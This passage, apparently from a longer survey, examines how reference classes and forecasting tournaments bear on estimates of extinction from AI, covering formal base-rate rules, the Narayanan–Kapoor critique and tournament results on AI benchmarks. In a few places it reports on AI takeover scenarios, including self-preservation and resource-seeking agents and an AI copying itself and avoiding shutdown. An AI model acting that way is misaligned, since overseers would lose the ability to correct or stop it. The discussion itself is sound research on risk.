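- About a dozen times, a human-like species has given rise to a more intelligent one, which wiped out its predecessor each time, so the rate is about 100%.

Alexander wanted to show that anyone who uses a base rate still has to argue for the reference class it comes from. He didn't endorse either number.

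Most of the 100 harmless inventions in the first count could not have killed everyone under any circumstances. The printing press, for example, is no evidence of how often people survive a dangerous invention. With all 100 included, the rule of succession gives the next invention a 1 in 102 chance of causing extinction. If only five could plausibly have done so, the rule gives 1 in 7. Almost all of that figure comes from the rule's starting assumption, so the smaller class is more relevant but provides very little evidence.

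The second count has more problems. More than 99% of the species that have ever lived are extinct, so we should expect nearly all of our distant ancestors to be gone whether or not a cleverer species replaced them. Some probably disappeared without anyone killing them, by slowly changing into a new species. Fossils from Kenya suggest that *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus*, one of Alexander's pairs, lived in the same region for several hundred thousand years, which doesn't look like a quick replacement.

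The Neanderthals are a better example because they died out within several thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and most people outside Africa have some Neanderthal ancestors. The count also leaves out chimpanzees and gorillas, which are less intelligent than humans and still exist, though people have destroyed much of their habitat. Freitas-Groff used a wider class, the effect of newly intelligent species on all other species, and his estimates of the share driven extinct ranged from 0 to 67%.

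Better counting would therefore make both figures less extreme, but they would still differ because AI is both an invention and a possible rival to human intelligence.

### Informal rules

Yudkowsky and Hanson had argued on a mailing list five years earlier about what makes a reference class legitimate. Hanson proposed a class for events that seem to have none, made up of every case in which somebody predicted an event and said that nothing like it had happened before. One could then check how often the predicted events happened and how long they took.

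Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, objected that Hanson already had a good idea of what the data would show when he chose this class. He asked why Hanson hadn't chosen predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N (as Hanson's does). There was also no existing list of such cases, so anyone collecting them would tend to remember those that supported their view. Yudkowsky thought a class was legitimate only if it was immediately obvious, like using earlier attempts to write a school curriculum to forecast a new one. He refused to define "obvious" because people would then argue over the definition.

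Hanson (2005) replied that detailed predictions are so often bad that even a crude outside view usually improves on them. He pointed to research in which simple formulas beat experts' intuition. But researchers typically tested such formulas on many cases with known outcomes, such as students' grades, so the results offer little support for predicting from a reference class with only a few members.

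Despite Yudkowsky's warning, these arguments suggest several rules.

#### The new case should fit in

The new case should be no more unlike the members of the class than they are unlike one another. A student's next essay, compared with the student's earlier ones, easily meets this condition, which is also the one behind Yudkowsky's barrel. A warning about AI, compared with religious prophecies, does not meet it, because the warning has a different source and proposed cause, while many of the prophecies reinterpret the same few books.

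But the rule is easier to pass when the members of the class differ widely. Animal brains, farming and factories have so little in common that AI fits easily among them. They may still be a poor guide to AI, because such different events may not share any cause that would make the next one turn out the same way.

Choosing a reference class also requires deciding which similarities count. A comment on *outside view as the main debiasing technique* points out that people need some understanding of how a case works before they can classify it. Someone who decides that a warning's source matters more than its emotional tone is already using an inside view.

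#### The class should be hard to vary

The physicist David Deutsch argues that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that one can't change its details and still explain the same facts. A similar test for a reference class is to change its definition slightly and see whether the base rate changes a lot. If it does, whoever chose the definition needs a reason for that choice.

The asteroid class passes because moving the size limit a little changes the frequency by a small and predictable amount. The class of extinct ancestors fails because adding living apes lowers the rate from 100% without making the cases obviously less relevant.

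*Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* gives an example from another dispute. If climate scientists are classed as mainstream scientists, their findings deserve a lot of trust. Someone who classes them as scientists working on politically charged questions can justify more doubt. Both descriptions are true, so the sceptic and the believer each need to explain why their chosen class is the one that predicts who is right.

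#### Outcomes should not decide membership

A list of "revolutionary inventions" leaves out inventions that failed to cause a revolution, so its success rate has to be 100%. The class of ancestral species has a similar problem, because people looking for species that a successor replaced will find species that are gone. Lawless's early list of technology controversies has less of this problem.

#### The class should come before the rate

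Choosing a class before learning its rate prevents people from trying several and reporting the one they like. Before a trial starts, medical researchers similarly register the outcome they will measure. In an argument about AI, one person could define the class and another collect the cases.

This is hard to do for prophecies, since everybody already knows the world hasn't ended. The rule also can't show that a class is relevant. Someone could register the class of predictions by people whose names end in N, count them honestly and still learn nothing about AI.

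### Whether to drop the term "outside view"

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the work on *AI 2027*, proposed that people stop using the terms "outside view" and "inside view". He had seen people apply "outside view" to at least seven methods, such as deferring to experts, and he guessed that only about a fifth of the uses he saw involved a reference class. He listed one well-known model of AI progress under both terms.

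Kokotajlo worried mainly that people trust these other methods because of studies that didn't test them. Someone who says "on the outside view, this is unlikely" may have counted 200 cases or may just find the idea weird. He didn't object to the methods themselves, but he wanted people to name their method so that a listener could ask which class they had used and why.

Yudkowsky predicted in the comments that people would start calling whatever they did "reference class forecasting". Another commenter defended the term "outside view". In his experience, people usually made clear which method they meant, and the methods all drew on statistics or similar cases without a causal model. He thought it would be enough to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", which wrongly suggests that there is only one. He also pointed out that the best forecasters in Tetlock's tournaments did well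 even though they too had many classes to choose from.

The same commenter gave an example of a neglected class, past claims that AI had reached the intelligence of an insect. Some people had argued that AI reached this level at about the time computers matched an insect's brain, so it should reach human intelligence when computers match a human brain. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom had written in 1998 that AI reached roughly the insect level in the 1970s, and the roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar comparison in an earlier book. The commenter argued that if clever people kept getting this impression from very different machines, the latest impression was weak evidence. A third commenter replied that Bostrom may only have meant "pretty dumb", in which case his remark doesn't belong in the class.

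Kokotajlo's proposal makes it easier to see what people disagree about, but it doesn't help them choose between two reference classes once each side has named its own.

### Formal rules

Philosophers and lawyers have proposed more exact rules, which are easiest to compare using the example of the 23-year-old driver with the small hatchback. In her insurer's records, the accident rate was 5% for all drivers in her city, 9% for those under 25, 3% for those with her model of car, and 5% for the 40 who matched her on both age group and model.

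Reichenbach's rule is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. This gives 5% if 40 drivers are enough for the statistics to be reliable. If they aren't, the rule doesn't determine whether to use 9% or 3%.

The philosopher Henry Kyburg worked with ranges instead of single rates. At 95% confidence, the range is 4.9–5.1% for all drivers in the city, 8.6–9.4% for those under 25, 2.5–3.5% for those with her model of car, and roughly 1–17% for the 40 who match on both. Two ranges conflict, in his sense, if neither lies inside the other. Leaving out one rule that makes no difference here, his method works roughly as follows:

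1. If two ranges conflict and one class contains the other, drop the larger class.
2. If one remaining range lies inside another, drop the wider range.
3. If the ranges left still conflict, report the shortest range that covers them all.

Step 1 removes the class of all drivers. Step 2 removes the class of 40, because its range is wide enough to contain both of the others. The ranges for her age and her car still conflict, so the answer is between 2.5% and 9.4%. This is less precise than Reichenbach's answer, but it better reflects the disagreement in the records.

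Edward Cheng, a law professor, treated the problem as a choice between statistical models in *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* (2009). His main example was Charles Shonubi, whom customs officers caught at a New York airport in 1991 with heroin in his stomach. To sentence him, the court had to estimate how much he had carried on seven earlier trips, and it used records of other Nigerian smugglers at the same airport. Critics asked why it hadn't used toll collectors, since Shonubi was also one. Cheng answered that a court only has to compare the classes that the two sides propose, not find the best of all possible classes.

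One way to compare them is the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for complexity:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L.

Here k is the number of rates that the model estimates, L is the probability it gives to the actual records, and a lower score is better. Splitting drivers by age improves the fit by 627 points, while splitting them by model of car improves it by only 50. If one side proposes age and the other proposes model of car, the score favors age and the estimate is 9%. Giving the 40 young hatchback drivers their own rate would improve the fit by another 0.9 points, which is less than the two-point penalty for an extra rate.

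The philosopher James Franklin replied to Cheng in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* (2010). He argued that the right class is the one defined by all the features relevant to the outcome, and that a feature is relevant if the outcome's frequency varies with it. This rule excludes her star sign but keeps both her age and her car, so the class is again the 40 drivers.

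| Rule | Class used for the driver | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach | The 40 who match on both, if that is enough data | 5%, or no answer |
| Kyburg | Drivers under 25 and drivers of her car, together | 2.5–9.4% |
| Cheng | Drivers under 25 | 9% |
| Franklin | The 40 who match on both | 5%, from very little data |

Cheng's answer depends on what people propose. A model that adjusts for age and car separately would fit better than a model that adjusts for only one of them, and would give her about 6%.

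#### Applying the rules to AI

The claim that AI will have killed every human being by 2070 can be compared with three reference classes. The prophecies are about 200 failed predictions of the end of the world. Futurists seldom predicted extinction, so the list of 24 general-purpose technologies can stand in for technology forecasts. The expert warnings are the 31 that Mazur graded. None of these cases was followed by extinction. Treating each case as an independent trial, which exaggerates how much data there is, gives 95% ranges for the chance of extinction of 0–1.8% for prophecies, 0–14% for technologies and 0–11% for expert warnings.

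| Rule | Prophecies | Technologies | Expert warnings | Measured trends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach | Chosen if the other classes are too small | Too few cases, or a tie | Too few cases, or a tie | No frequency |
| Kyburg | Chosen, giving 0–1.8% | Dropped as less precise | Dropped as less precise | No frequency |
| Cheng | Merged with the others | Merged with the others | Merged with the others | No frequency |
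| Franklin | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict | No frequency |

None of the rules apply to the trends, because a growth curve isn't a set of cases that each ended in extinction or didn't.

Kyburg's method picks the prophecies only because there are more of them, which gives them the narrowest range. That range lies inside the other two, so the three don't conflict and the method uses the most precise one. This result, which a sceptic may like, would change if historians had recorded fewer prophecies. One could also block the calculation at the start by denying that an AI researcher's warning is a prophecy.

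Cheng's method merges the three classes into one with 255 failures, since a single rate of zero fits the records as well as three separate zeros and has a smaller penalty. The rule of succession then gives a probability of 1 in 257. Under Franklin's criterion, no feature is relevant, because the outcome never varies. But nobody could have recorded a case of human extinction, so the lack of variation doesn't show that experts and prophets are equally unreliable.

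There is more data to apply the rules to if the outcome is simply that a warning came true. None of the 200 prophecies came true, but 18 of Mazur's 31 expert warnings did. Both Cheng and Franklin would therefore treat the source of a warning as relevant, which suggests a 58% chance that the warnings about AI will come true. A sceptic could reply that the prophets predicted the end of the world and Mazur's experts predicted limited harm, so the relevant feature is the size of the predicted disaster, which suggests a 0% chance.

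We can't tell from the data who is right, because the two features vary together. A warning that AI will kill everyone comes from experts and predicts an enormous disaster. History contains very few settled cases of that kind, such as Teller's worry about igniting the atmosphere, and more sophisticated statistics would not make up for the shortage.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against any class

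The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the search for a reference class is hopeless. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they reject animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, because we can't learn from any of them whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

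They see only two other ways to persuade a sceptic of a probability. One is to derive it from a reliable model of how the event would happen, which exists for asteroids but not for AI. The other is to rely on the judgment of a forecaster, who doesn't have to explain the number but needs a good record on similar questions. No forecaster has a record on questions similar enough to this one. We wouldn't believe someone who predicted that aliens would land within a year just because they had called many elections correctly.

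Narayanan and Kapoor add that a forecaster's track record hardly shows whether they exaggerate rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a number below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the two forecasts differ in only one case in a hundred, and only slightly. Telling which forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring method and about a trillion with another.

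This is a good reason not to trust an extinction estimate just because its author is good at predicting elections. But calling the exaggeration undetectable goes too far. Suppose the cautious forecaster gives 1% to each of 1,000 independent events whose true probability is one in a million. If the forecasts were right, about ten of the events would happen, but almost certainly none will. Testing forecasters on batches of rare events would catch this mistake much sooner, although skill at forecasting other rare events might not carry over to AI.

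They think a government that restricts people's freedom has to give reasons those people could accept, and that a guess presented as a percentage is not such a reason. They don't object to academics or companies forecasting extinction.

#### Freitas-Groff's defence of imperfect classes

Freitas-Groff had answered a similar objection a year earlier. He accepted that AI is unprecedented and that people can keep proposing rival classes indefinitely, but he thought some classes were still more plausible than others, and he used the classes as a starting point for discussion. Comparing them also shows what an estimate depends on. In his collection, someone who gives more weight to the effect of humans on other animals should be more worried about AI.

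He also argued that past cases can test the theories behind a forecast. Many people fear AI because they think any intelligent agent will tend to protect itself and gather resources. If they are right, intelligent animals, people and organisations should also tend to do this, and we can check whether they do.

Narayanan and Kapoor want one reference class that covers the whole path to extinction, but a class can tell us something even if it covers only a single step. Davidson's classes concern whether human-level AI will arrive, and the history of human effects on animals concerns what might happen after people lose control. None of these classes shows how likely people are to lose control.

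Freitas-Groff also thinks the spread of rates across many classes suggests a reasonable range. That is less convincing, because the spread depends on which classes he happened to think of.

#### Hickman's defence of numbers

Molly Hickman (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. Hickman works for Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public. She argues that numbers are useful even without a clear reference class, because people differ widely in how they interpret phrases like "very unlikely" and because a change in a forecast is informative in itself.

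Hickman's main example is the war in Ukraine. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The combined forecast was 34% on December 15, 45% on January 28 and 70% on February 11, while news coverage was mixed. Russia invaded on February 24. The forecast is impressive, but Hickman chose it knowing the outcome. The invasion was also a political event a few weeks away, and Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that people can forecast such events.

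Hickman gives another example of how numbers clarify a disagreement. One person thinks the chance of extinction from AI is one in a million, and another thinks it is 10%. Both agree they would worry more if a cyberattack using AI shut down the US power grid for a day. The first person gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise their extinction estimate to one in 1,000 if it happened. The second gives it an 80% chance and would raise theirs only to 10.2%, because they already expected something like it.

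The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack, followed by a one in 1,000 chance of extinction, already makes one in 100,000, which is ten times the original estimate. The error supports Hickman's case in a way, because nobody could have found it if the person had only said "very unlikely". But raising the original estimate to one in 100,000 would make the numbers consistent without giving anyone a reason to believe them.

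### What follows if there is no class

Some people conclude from the lack of a reference class that AI is safe. Alexander calls this inference, from having no idea what will happen to believing it will be fine, the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy." A more reasonable version of Cowen's argument is that stories of destruction are easier to tell than stories of how a complicated world holds together, so a persuasive story of doom is weak evidence. That could justify staying close to one's prior, but it doesn't show that the prior probability of doom is low.

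Cowen also called extinction a distant possibility, like every other imaginable future. Alexander considers whether this means that extinction is one of perhaps a hundred outcomes and so has a 1% chance. That estimate would depend on how finely someone divided up the other outcomes, and adding another hundred harmless futures to the list would halve it.

Alexander's own rule has the same weakness. He says that someone with total uncertainty about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. Someone totally uncertain about AI would then give 50% each to the claims that AI will kill everyone, that it will keep everyone alive but powerless, and that it will leave people in control. These probabilities add up to 150%, which is impossible because at most one of the claims can be true. Alexander doesn't use the rule for AI, where he claims some knowledge and puts the chance of extinction at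 33%, but the rule doesn't support anyone else's argument that ignorance makes the danger large.

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI. This is a view about when governments may limit freedom, and someone who thinks the risk is high can accept it. Narayanan and Kapoor still need to defend their own predictions, including their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk, and Hickman asked how large they thought the increase would be.

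Both sides also tell a story about aliens. In Alexander's story, astronomers see a starship 100 miles long approaching Earth, and it would be absurd to ignore it just because there is no base rate for starships. In Narayanan and Kapoor's story, two people announce without evidence an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, and it would be absurd to take them seriously. Neither story includes a record of past alien visits, but we worry about the starship because astronomers can see it and its size suggests that its builders are far more powerful than we are. AI falls somewhere between the two, since anyone can examine today's systems but nobody has yet seen one that could kill everyone.

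## How forecasters who relied on base rates have done on AI

Nobody can yet check a forecast of extinction by 2100. But many people who made such forecasts also answered questions about AI whose answers are now known, so we can test some of the reference classes they relied on. For example, a forecaster who distrusts claims about AI because earlier ones failed would probably also have expected slow progress on mathematics tests, and we can now compare that expectation with the actual scores.

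### The 2022 tournament

Most of the evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, whose good records were mainly on short-range questions about politics and economics. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear war, climate, biological threats or long-run risk in general. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed and revised them within their own group, and then debated and revised them again in mixed teams.

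The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions due in 2024 and 2030, and for written arguments that helped other people forecast better. They couldn't wait until 2100 to reward the longer forecasts, so they asked participants to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and rewarded the best predictions. This method, called reciprocal scoring, assumes that careful thought brings people closer to the truth, so participants can best predict other careful people's answers by thinking carefully themselves. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this works for extinction from AI, because there is so little evidence to think about.

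The median forecasts for 2100 were:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI kills everyone or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after GPT-4's release, and most kept their forecasts.

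Participants with the best reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of extinction from AI. The median was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. These results may be weaker evidence for the sceptics than they seem. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, points out that superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting one another. They are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together.

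The medians also depend on who took part and how the organisers asked. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw different examples. People who work with probabilities may be less affected by wording, but the experts and superforecasters had seen a list of seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%.

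### Two track records for the same technology

In the teams' summaries of their members' arguments, the sceptics cited the record of AI forecasting. One team wrote that AI experts and enthusiasts had "erred on the side of extreme optimism", and another mentioned Kurzweil's bold claims. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried than most, recalled that many of the others suspected that recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments.

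Sceptics also used a base rate for the catastrophe itself. One team argued that killing nearly everyone would be so hard that its probability was very low even on the broadest reading of the base rate. Another warned that forecasters tend to underestimate defensive measures when they have no base rate for them.

Among participants who gave higher estimates, one team noted that AI had often progressed faster on particular tasks than experts predicted. Another pointed to a tournament on the forecasting site Hypermind, where forecasters had underestimated progress on most AI benchmarks in 2022. The exception was the one benchmark related to safety, where they had overestimated it.

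Both sides were right about the record they chose. Forecasts of human-level AI had named dates that were too early, and forecasts of test scores had been too low. But any forecast that human-level AI would arrive by a given date was bound to fail if the date passed before such a machine existed, whereas forecasts of test scores can be too high or too low every year. Test scores are the better reference class for predicting another test score, but a sceptic can fairly object that a high score is not human-level AI.

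### Why debate changed so few minds

In April and May 2023 the Institute ran a smaller study, with people who disagreed even more, to find the cause of the disagreement. One possible explanation was careless forecasting. A tournament participant recalled people who gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is contradictory.

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group consisted of experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by other effective altruists. For eight weeks, the two groups read, debated online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

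During the study, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' arguments don't seem to explain much of the concerned group's fall, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that policymakers and the public had paid to AI risk since GPT-4.

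The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar body would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said the sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance. If it happened, their estimate of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%. If it didn't, the concerned group would worry less. Averaged over both outcomes, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or about 5%.

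#### Beliefs about how fast the world changes

The sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the arrival of more intelligent species, such as humans, whose spread led to the loss of large mammals on most continents. Each group kept the reference class it had brought to the debate. The sceptics were also less willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

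The 5% doesn't measure how much these starting points matter, because it comes from a single question and other evidence might close more of the gap. But other answers suggest that the expected speed of change matters a great deal:

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | Year 2450 | Year 2045 |
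| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| A severe outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The two groups nearly agree that very capable AI will arrive this century, but their dates for it taking over from humans are 405 years apart. They also nearly agree about the danger over a thousand years, which the sceptics put at 30%. If that risk built up at a constant rate, about 2.7% would fall before 2100. The sceptics' estimate for that period is much lower, at 0.12%, partly because the 30% also covers less extreme outcomes, such as the death of half of humanity or very low well-being among the people who remain.

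Someone who believes that the world changes slowly can therefore accept many of the arguments about AI and still expect little to happen in their lifetime. We can test that belief before 2100, at least as it applies to the pace of AI itself.

### What happened on the benchmarks

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had come due. Four concerned AI's results in tests and competitions. Three of these were about the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

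The table shows the probability that each group had given to what actually happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives a factor of about 65, but that is valid only if the results are independent. Someone who misjudges the general pace of AI is likely to be wrong about all four, so the true factor is much smaller.

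An earlier experiment had a similar result. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, superforecasters on Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margin. Steinhardt's own forecasts and the combined forecast on Metaculus did best. Machine learning researchers became better calibrated by the second year, but superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

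These results are evidence against using two of the sceptics' reference classes, past promises about AI and a world that usually changes slowly, to judge the pace of AI since 2021. This evidence is indirect, because the arguments quoted above were about catastrophe, and a sceptic may have reasoned differently about mathematics scores. Benchmarks are also more likely than other measures to show fast progress, since companies work hard to raise their scores.

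#### Caution worked better on climate technology

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts in each field were about equally accurate. The 2022 forecasts for climate technology had the opposite fault from those for AI:

| In 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
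| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, tonnes a year | 320,000 | 600,000 | 10,000 |

Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did on hydrogen, as they had on AI, but on hydrogen the experts were less accurate. A general rule that new technologies arrive more slowly than their developers expect would have improved forecasts about hydrogen and worsened forecasts about AI. In 2022 both could have been described as promising technologies with enthusiastic experts, so forecasters could not have used the rule to tell which would disappoint.

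Simple calculations also did well. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' forecasts with a forecast of no change and an extension of the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either one. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast, but none that it beat the trend.

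This partly supports using measured trends as a reference class, though the comparison covers every subject, not only AI. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. "No change" is a safe prediction for both, but it would have been badly wrong for the AI benchmarks.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

A commenter on Hadshar's post warned that forecasts of slow progress tend to be proved wrong earlier than forecasts of fast progress. Someone who expected AI to win the Olympiad gold medal in 2035 was proved wrong in 2025, but someone who expects human-level AI by 2035 can't be proved wrong until then. A fair comparison therefore needs to include some forecasts of very fast progress whose dates have already passed.

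*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, predicted that by the middle of that year AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The best published score that summer was about 75%, and no model had reached 85% by the end of the year.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, graded its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It estimated that progress on the measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of its descriptions of what AI would be like were on track. At that pace, the events predicted for the 32 months from the scenario's publication to the end of 2027 would take about 49 months, until spring 2029. The project found that progress on the measurable quantities was slower than it had predicted, even though people who grade their own forecasts can choose lenient measures.

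The forecasters who expected the fastest progress were wrong too, though 65% of the predicted pace is a smaller miss than it may sound. The scenario had AI transforming the world within three years, and a delay of about 17 months would make little difference to someone who had expected the change to take centuries. One year of results is also a short test, because the scenario's boldest predictions depend on AI speeding up AI research, and most of that was due after 2025.

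#### The 2026 panel

The Institute has since set up a panel of experts whom it surveys repeatedly. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The definition of AGI was demanding, requiring AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

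On this question, the superforecasters were no longer the more sceptical group. That doesn't show that either group has become more accurate, because none of these dates has arrived. The Institute thinks recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. If the Institute is right, the forecasters who underestimated progress in 2022 have moved in the right direction but not far enough.

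### Why the record doesn't settle the risk of catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. Its measure of accuracy covers every subject, so a participant who was right about AI and wrong about hydrogen might look average. Still, the result gives no support to anyone who would defer to either the more worried or the less worried forecasters about extinction on the grounds that they are more accurate.

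Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they can't be embarrassed by being proved wrong. This may be true, but the pattern also fits someone who sincerely expects little harm from AI until it becomes much more capable.

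If AI hasn't caused human extinction by 2100, that would be only weak evidence about which group had the better estimate. The superforecasters gave this outcome a probability of 99.62% and the AI experts 97%, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9962/0.97 = 1.027. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely to be right would end up favouring the superforecasters by 50.7% to 49.3%. The result of one mathematics contest in 2025 distinguished between the groups far better than this would.

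#### How overestimates stay hidden

Narayanan and Kapoor's calculation, in which one forecaster knows every true probability and the other never goes below 1%, shows why a longer record of ordinary forecasts doesn't help much. Write ε for the lowest probability that the cautious forecaster will give, here 0.01. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only a fraction ε of events. On those events, the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, favours the better forecaster by an average of about ε/4. Over all events the average advantage is therefore

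ε × ε/4 = ε²/4 = 0.000025.

Luck makes scores vary from one event to the next by far more than the advantage. The random error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so the number needed to detect the advantage grows as 1/ε⁴, which is 100 million. With the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, the advantage is about ε³/3, and the number of forecasts needed grows as 1/ε⁶, which is a trillion.

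Underestimates of a rare event's probability are much easier to detect once the event happens. A forecaster who gave it a probability of zero gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that unsure forecasters have a reason to choose the higher end of their range. That reason applies to rare events that people survive, but it is weak for extinction, since nobody would be left to score the forecasts. The tournament's long-range questions also rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts rather than the outcome.

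Narayanan and Kapoor added that if one had to trust either group, one should trust the superforecasters, because earlier research had found that they did better than experts. The 2025 results weaken that argument, because the two groups were about equally accurate overall and the superforecasters did worse on AI.

#### If the sceptics were wrong only about speed

The benchmark results might still seem to favour the experts' 3%, since people who underestimated AI may also have underestimated its dangers. After the tournament, the Institute asked participants how likely extinction would be by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. The question covered extinction from any cause, so the comparison with AI risk is only approximate:

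| Median among those who answered | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| Extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |

Faster AI would therefore more than quadruple the superforecasters' estimate of the risk, by their own reckoning. The experts' estimate would rise too, and would still be six times the superforecasters'. Most of the disagreement in these answers is about what happens after AGI arrives, which benchmark scores don't measure.

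Rosenberg and colleagues found something similar when they looked for evidence that could change people's minds. Progress in many AI capabilities seemed unlikely to sway either side much. The concerned group mostly wanted to know whether research on controlling AI was succeeding, while the sceptics wanted evidence that AI systems were seeking power in harmful ways or helping to develop lethal technologies.

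## Combining several classes into one estimate

A forecaster who can't decide between reference classes can use several. In *Model Combination and Adjustment*, Muehlhauser (2013) proposed taking an estimate from each class, combining them with more weight on the classes that seem more relevant, and then adjusting the result for anything known about the case that the classes leave out.

His example is choosing a restaurant on a first visit to San Francisco. Online reviews, a friend's opinion and his usual enjoyment of Asian food are three outside views, and together they point to a Thai restaurant. Then somebody gives him a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour. None of the three views accounts for the fruit, so he now expects to enjoy dinner less.

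Muehlhauser notes that the election forecaster Nate Silver and many venture capitalists combine models this way, as did the best political forecasters in Tetlock's early research. He also answers Yudkowsky's complaint that people who rely on one class make forecasts more precise than their knowledge allows, such as a doubling time of between a month and a year for the next growth mode. Using several classes shows how uncertain such a forecast is.

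The charity evaluator GiveWell (2014) drew a similar distinction. "Sequence thinking" means breaking a question into steps, making a best guess at each and accepting whatever follows. "Cluster thinking" means comparing what several separate perspectives imply. The four-step calculation that gave 2.1% for an AI catastrophe is an example of sequence thinking. GiveWell credits that style with making assumptions easy to see, but one badly wrong guess can ruin the whole calculation.

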